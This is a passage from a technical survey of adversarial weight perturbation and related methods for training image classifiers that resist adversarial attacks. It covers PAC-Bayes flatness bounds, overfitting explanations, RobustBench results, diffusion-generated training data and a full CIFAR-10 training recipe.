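Random noise does have a use when the weights will be noisy. Some low-power analogue chips store weights imprecisely, so a network has to tolerate random errors. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 to tolerate such errors, using clean images throughout. They then added noise to the trained weights and measured test accuracy. The table gives each method's best result over the perturbation sizes they tried.

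| Noise level in testing | No perturbation | Random perturbation | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 78.96% | 81.15% |
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 77.65% | 79.12% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 76.26% | 76.82% |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 71.04% | 66.51% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 61.36% | 53.61% |

SAM works better when the noise is small or absent, and random perturbation works better when it is large. The first row is the relevant one for AWP, since a defended classifier normally runs with the exact weights training produced. In that row, SAM improved test accuracy by 1.8 points and random noise slightly lowered it. This agrees with the 2020 comparison, although Jacobson and colleagues did not use adversarial images.

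They also investigated why large SAM perturbations fail. With a radius of 0.8, accuracy without noise fell to 72.3%, and the gradients at the perturbed weights became very small. They attribute this to strong gradient-based perturbations quickly driving the network into a flat region where the loss is still high, after which training stalls. Random perturbations caused a milder version of the same problem.

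Their solution was to start with no perturbation and increase it gradually during training. At the highest noise level, this raised accuracy from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM and from 61.4% to 65.3% for random perturbation. It also raised the best final radius for SAM from 0.3 to 1.0. The stalled training resembles what happened to AWP at γ = 0.02, where the landscape was flattest but training robustness fell. If the cause is the same, gradually increasing γ might allow larger weight perturbations in adversarial training too.

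## Why weight perturbation narrows the gap: the explanations tested

AWP raises robust accuracy in most settings, but the reason is disputed. Wu and colleagues credit the flatter weight loss landscape and support this with a PAC-Bayes bound. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), by Chaojian Yu and colleagues, argues instead that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. The two explanations are hard to separate because networks usually become sharper as they overfit. The most informative results are therefore those where flatness, overfitting and robustness do not change together.

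### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the test error of a network whose weights carry random noise. Let u be the noise, n the number of training images, and P a prior, which is a distribution over weights fixed before training. In this argument ρ counts errors, so it is the share of training images on which some permitted attack succeeds, and ρ_test is the same share for new images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

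$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho_{\text{test}}(w+u)]\le\rho(w)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first term on the right is the robust training error. The term in braces is average-case flatness, the rise in that error when noise is added to the weights. The last, a complexity term, grows as the noisy weights move away from the prior. Wu and colleagues choose the noise so that the complexity term is constant, and conclude that flatness bounds the robust generalisation gap. They argue that AWP controls this bound through worst-case flatness.

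PAC-Bayes bounds also apply to adversarial errors, because they hold for any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the weights and one labelled image. A loss that is 1 when some permitted attack succeeds and 0 otherwise meets that condition. But training uses PGD, which only approximates the worst attack, and it lowers cross-entropy rather than the number of adversarial errors.

The left-hand side of the bound also describes a network with noisy weights, but a deployed classifier normally uses exact weights. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the bound that covers the exact network. This version requires the noise to be small enough that, at least half the time, no output changes by more than a set fraction of a chosen margin.

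### Checking the constant

Wu and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² in every weight, and noise with the same variance. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians depends only on the distance between their centres. With σ = α‖w‖, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}$$

The AWP paper prints 1/(2α), without the square. The proof by Jin and colleagues contains the same ‖w‖²/(2σ²) term for each layer, which supports the corrected value. The AWP paper also puts the logarithm outside the division by n when it first states the bound, then puts it back inside in the next expression. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the first version would make the last term about 15 even if the KL divergence were zero.

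Setting σ from the trained weights breaks the rule that the prior must not depend on the training data. Jin and colleagues fix this by proving the bound for a grid of σ values chosen in advance, which adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound.

A more serious problem appears when the noise is as large as AWP's perturbation. At γ = 0.005, AWP moves the weights by 0.5% of their length. A PreAct ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and Gaussian noise in d weights has a length close to σ√d. Matching the two lengths gives α ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the KL divergence is then d/(2γ²), or about 2.2 × 10¹¹. With 50,000 training images, the complexity term is about 8,400, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

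| Length of the noise relative to the weights | KL divergence | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 8,400 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 140 |
| 1 | 5.5 × 10⁶ | 42 |
| 42 | 3,100 | 1 |

A bound is called vacuous if it permits any possible error rate. The complexity term would fall to 1 only if the noise were 42 times as long as the weights, which would destroy almost all of the trained network. With noise at AWP's scale, reaching 1 would take more than three trillion training images. Even with the misprinted constant, the complexity term is about 10.

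AWP limits the perturbation of each layer separately, while this noise has the same variance everywhere. If the noise is instead matched to each layer's limit, a layer with d_l weights contributes d_l/(2γ²) to the KL divergence, and the total is still d/(2γ²).

### From average to worst case

The last step replaces the average over noise with its maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]\le\max_u\rho(w+u)$$

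Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so a maximum over all of it would be useless. This step in the argument works if the maximum covers a ball containing nearly all the noise, with a small allowance for the rest. AWP finds only an approximate maximum, using one gradient step on one batch.

Even if the upper bound is valid, it gives no reason to prefer worst-case weight perturbation to random perturbation. The PAC-Bayes bound contains the average loss under random weight perturbations, which training with random noise lowers directly. This suggests that random perturbation should work at least as well as AWP, but in the 2020 tests random perturbation barely improved robust accuracy at any size. The correlations that Stutz and colleagues measured also favoured average-case flatness, so they do not explain AWP's advantage either.

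At AWP's scale, the flatness term is also close to zero in networks trained without AWP, because random noise that small barely affects a trained network. If flatness at γ = 0.005 bounded the gap, standard adversarial training could hardly produce a gap of 41 points. The complexity term, which the argument sets aside as a constant, makes up almost the whole bound.

A vacuous bound can still help researchers choose what to measure. In the 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images tracked the gap, unlike the other flatness measures. That is experimental evidence for the measure, not for the bound, because a bound of 8,400 would hold equally well if flatter networks generalised worse. The PAC-Bayes argument is a reasonable motivation for AWP but does not explain its results.

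### Adding correlations between weights

Jin and colleagues question a different part of the theory, the use of independent noise for every weight. They allow the noise to be correlated, with R_l as the correlation matrix for layer l. Leaving out factors that depend only on the network's size, their complexity term is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,\Phi\,S^2-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(nL/\delta)}{m^2n}}$$

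B limits the length of an input image, L is the number of layers, and m is the margin by which a training prediction must be correct. Φ grows with the size of the weight matrices, and S grows with the correlations among the rows and columns of the noise in each layer.

For example, if the noise in two weights has a correlation of 0.5, the determinant of their correlation matrix R is 0.75, so −ln det R is 0.29, and the largest eigenvalue of R is 1.5. Without correlation, −ln det R is 0 and the largest eigenvalue is 1. Lower correlation therefore reduces both terms that depend on it.

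The theory gives only weak support for penalising correlation. The noise is a device in the proof, so a researcher can choose independent noise for any network, which already minimises both correlation terms. The theorem assumes ℓ2 attacks on plain ReLU networks, but most of the experiments use ℓ∞ attacks on residual networks. Φ contains the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input. For 18 layers with a norm of 2 each, the product is about 7 × 10¹⁰, so this bound is probably vacuous for deep networks too.

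Second-order statistics optimisation (S²O) adds a penalty on estimated correlations to the adversarial training loss. It treats the trained weights as the centre of a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian. It approximates that inverse by two factors, one from the activations entering the layer and one from the curvature of the loss. The penalty uses only the activation factor and only the last layer, but each epoch still takes about 20% longer.

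The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack when Jin and colleagues added S²O, AWP or both to TRADES.

| Setting | TRADES | With S²O | With AWP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 29.9% |

S²O improves TRADES in all three settings, but AWP improves it more. Adding S²O to AWP helps in two settings but makes the result 0.3 points worse on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet. PGD-20 accuracy on that network rose from 59.7% to 61.1%, so S²O would have appeared to help if PGD-20 had been the only test.

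A second experiment varied the strength of the penalty in standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength | PGD-20, training images | PGD-20, test images | Gap, in points | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.6 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 62.0% | 53.8% | 8.2 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.5% | 55.1% | 6.4 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.3% | 54.6% | 5.7 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.4% | 54.2% | 5.1 | 46.5% |
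| 0.4 | 58.4% | 52.9% | 5.5 | 46.7% |

Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.3 narrows the gap by three points, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack falls by two. At 0.3 the network has nearly half the original gap but is less robust than the network without S²O. The results support S²O as a modest regulariser at low strength, but they do not show that lowering a PAC-Bayes bound makes networks robust, or that a smaller gap under PGD is enough to make them so.

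### The rival explanation: suppressing overfitting

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* begins by training a PreAct ResNet-18 with AWP, varying the perturbation size from one-eighth of the usual limit to eight times that limit. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it significantly. Yu and colleagues conclude that tolerance of weight changes does not in itself improve robustness. They argue that AWP helps because it stops the network from fitting its training attacks too closely.

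They tested this by computing the weight perturbation from selected images. Their loss stationary condition (LSC) groups attacked images by their current loss:

$$\mathrm{LSC}[p,q]=\{\,x' : p\le\ell(f_w(x'),y)\le q\,\}$$

The condition only selects the images whose loss lies between p and q. Despite its name, it does not require a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. In each run, AWP used the images from one such loss range to choose v, and Yu and colleagues measured robust test accuracy under PGD-20.

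Perturbing the weights against small-loss images was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, whereas using large-loss images did not stop it and also lowered robust accuracy. This favours the rival explanation, because making the network resist weight changes helped only for images it had already begun to fit.

Ordinary AWP may choose a poor direction because badly fitted images can have much more influence on v than the well-fitted images that matter for overfitting. The size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the true class's logit is one minus the true class's probability. This is about 0.95 for an attacked image with a loss of 3, but about 0.10 for one with a loss of 0.1.

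Robust weight perturbation (RWP) removes that influence by computing v only from images whose loss is at or below a threshold c_min, in up to ten gradient steps. (The AWP paper uses the same initials for random weight perturbation.) If four attacked images have losses of 0.4, 1.2, 2.5 and 3.1, and the threshold is 1.7, RWP uses the first two to choose v. If one step raises their losses to 1.5 and 1.9, only the first image affects the next step. RWP stops updating v once every loss is above 1.7, and the training update then uses all four images at the perturbed weights.

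A threshold of zero gives standard adversarial training, and an infinite threshold gives AWP. The threshold of 1.7 used for CIFAR-10 and SVHN corresponds to a probability of 18% for the true class, so the attack has succeeded on some of the "small-loss" images. For CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%.

In the 2022 experiments on a PreAct ResNet-18, RWP had the highest PGD-20 accuracy in every setting. Each pair of figures gives results for the best checkpoint, then the last.

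| Dataset and attack | Standard training | AWP | RWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.32% → 45.08% | 55.54% → 54.64% | 58.55% → 58.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.40% → 66.02% | 72.72% → 72.48% | 74.47% → 73.84% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.79% → 20.95% | 30.89% → 30.48% | 31.17% → 30.64% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 40.95% → 36.24% | 45.63% → 44.98% | 45.71% → 45.05% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.22% → 45.13% | 59.49% → 55.16% | 61.15% → 57.45% |
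| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.71% → 65.25% | 72.80% → 68.40% | 73.35% → 69.48% |

For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, the rival explanation accounts for most of AWP's benefit at the end of training. AWP's last checkpoint is 9.6 points above the standard one, and early stopping alone would recover 7.2 of those points. The remaining 2.3 could come from longer training without overfitting, or from flatness itself.

SVHN under ℓ2 attacks is a clear exception. AWP raises the best robust accuracy by 6.1 points even though it makes overfitting worse. Test accuracy falls 4.4 points after the best checkpoint, compared with 1.5 for standard training, so the gain cannot come from suppressing that late fall. The AWP paper reports the same pattern in its own runs.

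RWP's advantage over AWP is also less certain than the PGD figures suggest. On a WideResNet-34-10 with standard training, RWP reached 62.9% under PGD-20 and AWP reached 58.6%, but under CW the lead shrank from 4.3 points to 0.8 (56.6% against 55.8%). With TRADES, RWP led by 2.2 points under CW. RWP's natural accuracy was higher than AWP's by 1.2 points in standard training and 1.6 points with TRADES, which supports the claim that perturbing against hard images does some harm.

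RWP also needs more computation than AWP. AWP adds one gradient computation to each update, while RWP can add up to ten. RWP stops early when no image remains below the threshold.

### Which images cause the overfitting

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), largely the same group, looked for the training images responsible for robust overfitting in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They first trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with attack sizes ε from 0 to 10/255. Weak attacks produced mostly small losses and no robust overfitting. Strong attacks produced a mixture of small and large losses, and robust accuracy fell late in training.

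Yu and colleagues then fixed ε at 8/255 and removed images according to their loss. Removing small-loss images from the start of training prevented overfitting, but removing large-loss images before overfitting began, for example at epoch 100, did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the training attacks on these images become too weak to be useful.

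The experiment does not show that these images are harmful in themselves, because dropping an image whenever its loss is small also stops the network from fitting it further. This acts like early stopping applied to each image separately. The two removals also began at different times, which makes them harder to compare.

Dong and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that memorising large-loss images causes robust overfitting. The two accounts may partly describe the same images at different stages, because an image with a large loss at epoch 100 becomes a small-loss image once the network has memorised it. But overfitting continued after large-loss images were removed, so memorising them cannot be its only cause.

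Discarding small-loss images also wastes training data. Yu and colleagues instead proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps these images but raises their loss. They tried two ways of doing so:

- Loss scaling multiplies a small loss up to the threshold, which is 1.5 for CIFAR-10. A loss of 0.3 is multiplied by 5, and so is its gradient. The effect is like using a larger learning rate for that image, which stops the network from settling into a close fit.
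- Weight perturbation computes v from the small-loss images, much as RWP does.

The table gives their 2022 results for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, again with the best checkpoint followed by the last.

| Network | Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Standard training | 52.29% → 44.43% | 47.99% → 42.08% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Loss scaling | 56.90% → 56.87% | 28.12% → 26.93% |
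| PreAct ResNet-18 | Weight perturbation | 58.48% → 57.65% | 50.70% → 50.32% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Standard training | 55.57% → 47.37% | 52.13% → 46.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Loss scaling | 64.73% → 63.94% | 35.00% → 34.51% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Weight perturbation | 62.50% → 61.91% | 54.65% → 54.56% |

Loss scaling almost eliminates the late fall in robust accuracy, but at the best checkpoints its AutoAttack accuracy is 17 to 20 points below that of standard training. Yu and colleagues trace this to the sensitivity to logit scaling that Hitaj and colleagues had found in GAIRAT. They kept the method only to test the cause of overfitting. Its results show that a network can stop overfitting and still be much less robust.

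The weight-perturbing version improves robustness under AutoAttack by 2.7 points on the smaller network and 2.5 on the larger one. But its 54.65% on the WideResNet-34-10 is not clearly better than ordinary AWP, which reached 54.0% in the original tests and 55.0% in tests by Kanai and colleagues. Much of the benefit of choosing small-loss images may therefore disappear under a stronger attack. A fair comparison would run both methods in the same setup.

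Raising the threshold reduced overfitting further, but above 1.5, robust accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed. Reversing the adjustment, so that small losses became even smaller, reduced robustness and did not remove the overfitting. These results support a limited version of the rival explanation, in which preventing a very close fit to the training attacks helps as long as the method does not damage the network in other ways.

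### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Flatness is not sufficient for robustness either. In *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), Walter, Adilova and colleagues studied how adversarial examples relate to relative flatness. In their 2026 paper, they found flat regions where networks are confidently wrong.

The curvature of the cross-entropy makes this easy to see. Opazo gives an exact formula for relative flatness in the last layer. For one image and two classes, it reduces to

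$$\|h\|^2\;p_1\,p_2\;\|w_1-w_2\|^2$$

Here h is the vector of features entering the last layer, w₁ and w₂ are the two classes' weights, and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. The correct label does not appear in the formula. If the true class has a probability of 0.9, the product p₁p₂ is 0.09. At the decision boundary it rises to 0.25. If an attack continues until the true class has a probability of 0.001, the product falls to about 0.001, and the loss is very flat even though the prediction is badly wrong.

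This weakens the case for flatness as a general explanation more than it weakens the case for AWP. AWP minimises the loss at the perturbed weights, so a flat region with a high loss is still a poor solution by that measure.

Opazo's corrected bound also shows what flatness leaves out. If d is a change in the features, g the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and D the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, then

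$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\le\|d\|\,\|g\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

The curvature term alone leaves out the effect of the gradient g. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the median bound was 4% above the actual rise for feature changes of 0.001%, but 38 times too large for changes of 1%. Turning the bound into a guarantee for images also requires a limit on how fast the features change with the image. A flat weight landscape does not provide that limit, so it cannot certify robustness by itself.

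Opazo also found a problem with using flatness penalties to prove that flatness causes good generalisation. Training to lower the convenient upper bound on relative flatness can change the predictions of two equivalent networks differently, which Opazo confirmed in 45 paired tests. Any effect on generalisation may therefore not come from flatness. AWP does not use that bound, but it also changes several things at once, including how closely the network fits its training attacks.

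### Robustness without adversarial training

The 2024 finding that SAM alone gives some robustness to small ℓ2 attacks is better evidence that tolerance of weight changes can directly improve robustness. SAM never trains on attacked images, so this robustness cannot come from reduced overfitting to them.

A fully connected first layer shows how the two kinds of perturbation are related. If W is its weight matrix and δ is a change to the image x, then

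$$W(x+\delta)=(W+V)x,\qquad V=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

Changing the image by δ has the same effect as changing the weights by V, and the length of V relative to W is at most ‖δ‖/‖x‖. A CIFAR-10 image whose colour values are all 0.5 has a length of about 28, so an ℓ2 attack with ε = 32/255, the size used in the SAM tests, corresponds to a weight change of at most 0.45%. This is close to AWP's usual limit of 0.5%. A network that tolerates every weight change of that size on this image also withstands the attack.

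The match is only approximate in real training. SAM and AWP choose one perturbation for a whole batch, while an attacker can choose a different δ for every image. A convolutional layer also applies the same filters across the whole image. Stronger attacks correspond to much larger weight changes than SAM and AWP make. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 can correspond to a 6.3% change in the first layer, more than twelve times AWP's usual limit. This difference helps explain why AWP still needs attacked images.

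## Where the two methods appear in current training recipes

In late 2020, RobustBench's front page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranked AWP with extra data fourth among CIFAR-10 defences at 60.04%, MART with extra data ninth at 56.29%, and AWP without extra data tenth at 56.17%. By May 2026, the same three networks ranked 32nd, 53rd and 55th among the 75 defended networks that Croce and colleagues offer for download. The top network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. None of the 75 is newer than 2024, so the list misses the most recent methods.

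Most of the newer networks near the top are larger and learn from millions of synthetic images. Several recipes that use only the original training images still include AWP.

### Recipes that build on AWP

Three later methods use AWP, or may use it, without adding images. Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT) uses a network trained on clean images to guide the decision boundary of the robust network. RobustBench lists one LBGAT entry for CIFAR-100 as "combined with AWP". DAJAT, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), adds an augmentation strategy to TRADES-AWP. LAS-AT learns the settings of the training attack instead of fixing them.

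The table gives robust accuracies from RobustBench, each the lowest that any attack has achieved. The decoupled KL loss is a modified version of the TRADES regulariser. The last four rows are recipes that use synthetic images.

| Recipe | Network | Synthetic images | AWP | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | None | Yes | 56.17% | 28.86% |
| LAS-AT | WideResNet-34-10 | None | Not noted | 56.26% | 30.77% |
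| LBGAT with AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | None | Yes | – | 31.20% |
| DAJAT | WideResNet-34-10 | None | Yes | 57.81% | 31.85% |
| Decoupled KL | WideResNet-34-10 | None | Not noted | 57.09% | 31.91% |
| Better diffusion models | WideResNet-28-10 | Millions | None listed | 67.31% | 38.77% |
| Decoupled KL | WideResNet-28-10 | Millions | Not noted | 67.73% | 39.18% |
| Better diffusion models | WideResNet-70-16 | Millions | None listed | 70.69% | 42.66% |
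| Scaling study | WideResNet-94-16 | Millions | None listed | 73.71% | – |

The lack of a note about AWP in a method's RobustBench entry is only weak evidence that the method doesn't use it. DAJAT is built on AWP, and its entry has no such note either, so the ranking alone can't show whether LAS-AT or decoupled KL uses AWP.

Differences between rows are also poor measures of what AWP adds. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT with AWP scores 1.9 points higher than another LBGAT network of the same size (31.20% against 29.33%), but the two used slightly different limits on the attack, and their file names suggest that another setting changed too. DAJAT beats the original AWP entry by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100, but both use AWP, so the lead must come from the augmentation or other changes in training. The reliable estimates of AWP's effect still come from tests that train with and without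 it in the same setup, such as those in the AWP paper and in later work by Kanai and colleagues.

The best CIFAR-100 entry for a WideResNet-34-10 trained without synthetic images uses decoupled KL and AutoAugment and reaches 32.52%, 3.7 points above AWP's own 2020 entry. Sehwag and colleagues trained the same architecture with a million synthetic images from an older generator and reached 31.15%, almost exactly the result of LBGAT with AWP and no synthetic images. Weight perturbation and synthetic images can thus lead to similar accuracies when the images are few and of moderate quality.

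### The decoupled KL loss

TRADES and MART both use the KL divergence to keep the clean and attacked predictions close. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, split its gradient into two parts. Let p and q be the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked images. Let Δ_jk be the logit of class j minus the logit of class k on the clean image, and Δ'_jk the same difference on the attacked image. The KL divergence then has the same gradients as

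$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}p_j\,p_k\,\big(\Delta_{jk}-\Delta'_{jk}\big)^2\;-\;\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

provided that training treats some quantities as constants. In the first part, only the clean differences Δ_jk can change. In the second, only the attacked prediction q can. The first part is a weighted squared error that moves the clean prediction towards the attacked one, and the second is a cross-entropy that moves the attacked prediction towards the clean one.

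The misclassified image from the MART example illustrates this. With the true class listed first, its clean prediction was (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) and its attacked prediction was (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The squared error pushes the true class's logit down on the clean image with a strength of 0.28, and the cross-entropy pushes it up on the attacked image with a strength of 0.20.

Cui and colleagues let the squared error act on the attacked logits too, which in the example would add another 0.28 to the upward push if the weights stayed the same. They also bring information about the whole class into the weights p_j p_k, because a wrong prediction on a hard image gives misleading weights. MART strengthens the KL term on these same images, whereas the new loss makes the term depend less on the network's wrong prediction.

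The closest comparison on RobustBench suggests that decoupled KL helps slightly. With a WideResNet-28-10 and 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-100, it leads the TRADES-based recipe by 0.4 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 of natural accuracy, though part of that could come from other training settings. The project's code page, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler (DKL) Divergence Loss*, describes a successor with a smoother weight function. The developers also tested the successor on CLIP, a model that links images with text, but for knowledge distillation, where one network learns to imitate another.

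### Synthetic images

The largest gains since AWP came from training on images generated by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) showed how much the choice of generator matters. (Zekai Wang led this work, and Yisen Wang led the MART paper.) They kept almost the same training method as an earlier paper by Rebuffi and colleagues but replaced its generated images with ones from a newer diffusion model, EDM. With a WideResNet-28-10, a million generated images and the same batch size and number of epochs, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.7% to 64.0%.

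EDM was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method needs no outside photographs. Its images come with labels because the user chooses the class of each image before generating it.

Wang and colleagues then varied the size of the generated set while keeping training fixed at 400 epochs. Each epoch used 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones, so the whole run used 14 million generated images, counting repeats. Dividing 14 million by the size of the generated set gives the average number of times each generated image appeared in training.

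| Generated images | Average views of each | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 3 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

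Robust overfitting shrinks steadily as generated images are added and is gone at 500,000 images. Adding 100,000 also raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 4.5 points, more than AWP added to any of the five methods in its original AutoAttack tests.

Accuracy levels off after about a million generated images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. The length of training is another likely cause, since a run that draws 14 million images can't make full use of a set of 50 million. Their results fit both explanations. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's accuracy, from 54.6% to 53.1%.

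Image quality also affects robust accuracy. Researchers measure it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. Training on EDM images made in 5 steps (FID 35.5) gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 57.8%. Using 20 steps (FID 1.8) raised the accuracy to 63.4%, and more steps brought no further gain.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses these generators in a second way, by aligning the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training, and reports consistent improvements across datasets. So generated images evidently don't pass on everything useful that a diffusion model has learned.

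### Whether AWP still helps when data are plentiful

AWP's benefit should shrink as the training set grows. Part of that benefit comes from suppressing robust overfitting, which half a million synthetic images already do. Extra images also flatten the weight loss landscape on their own, by about as much as AWP did in the average-case measurements by Stutz and colleagues.

AWP's small gain on RST fits this expectation. Its larger gain on the pre-trained network is also consistent with it, because that network's final training was on the smaller CIFAR-10 set, where it could still overfit.

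Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the training images falls as the number of generated images grows, so the network is already having difficulty fitting its data. AWP makes fitting harder still, especially at large γ. However, AWP's gain on SVHN under ℓ2 attacks did not come from reducing overfitting, so a similar gain might persist with a larger dataset.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the scaling study that followed varied AWP in their main experiments. Their high rankings show that a strong recipe can do without AWP, but they don't rule out that adding it would help. A direct test would train the 2023 recipe with and without AWP at several dataset sizes, retuning γ each time.

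The 2023 recipe does contain a milder method with a related aim. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average as the final network:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.995\,\bar w+0.005\,w$$

This average mostly covers the weights from the last few hundred updates. Izmailov and colleagues proposed weight averaging in 2018 as a way to find wider optima, or flatter regions of the loss. Averaging needs no extra gradients, so AWP would be hard to justify on a large dataset if averaging already provides most of the flatness that can still be gained there.

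### Scaling the recipe up

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far the 2023 recipe could go with more computation. They kept its TRADES loss, attack and weight averaging, and trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the test loss with a formula much like those for language models:

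$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E also depend on the quality of the images.

The fit showed that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for the amount of computation they spent on training. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with about the same total computation, reached 71.59% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69% for the original network with 267 million. The best result, 73.71%, came from a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, drawn from about 300 million different synthetic images.

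Bartoldson and colleagues also trained one network only on synthetic images, showing it each image once, and it reached 71.7%. Because every image is new to the network, its training accuracy effectively measures its accuracy on unseen generated images, and the gap AWP was designed to narrow mostly disappears. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as the network's limited size or differences between generated and real images.

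The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards available in 2024. The forecast applies to one family of networks and one training method. AWP or another change in training could alter the formula's constants, but none of the runs tested this.

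Some of the missing 10% may be unreachable for any classifier. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5%. Three team members are a very small sample, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the true label.

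### One recipe in full

The smaller network from the 2023 paper, a WideResNet-28-10 with SiLU activations, is a reasonable starting point for CIFAR-10. It reaches 91.1% natural accuracy and 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five training runs.

1. Generate five million labelled images with EDM, using 20 steps for each. Score them with an ordinary classifier and keep the best fifth of each class.
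2. Build batches of 512 images, 30% real and 70% generated. Apply only random crops and horizontal flips, and use label smoothing of 0.1.
3. Attack each image with PGD-10 at a step size of 2/255, raising the KL divergence as in TRADES.
4. Lower the TRADES loss with β = 5. Use stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.2 on a cyclic schedule with cosine annealing.
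5. After each update, add the new weights to the running average.
6. Train for 400 epochs, and choose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on held-out images.
7. Test the chosen network once with the full AutoAttack.

Several of these settings matter little. Varying β from 5 to 8 changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, though natural accuracy fell by 0.9. Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment and two other augmentation methods did no better than crops and flips. Label smoothing added 0.5 points. In a separate comparison with five million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 added 1.6 points but used more memory.

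AWP is most worth adding when no good generator is available, as may happen with a small or specialised dataset. The TRADES-AWP update in step 4 adds it, with γ = 0.005. Without generated images, step 6 is essential, because the best checkpoint in the 2023 tests came at around epoch 90 of 400. The gradual increase in perturbation size that helped Jacobson and colleagues on clean images would be easy to try, but its value in adversarial training is unproven.

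Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the computation in each training update, counting one pass of the images through the network as one unit. The last row extends their count to AWP.

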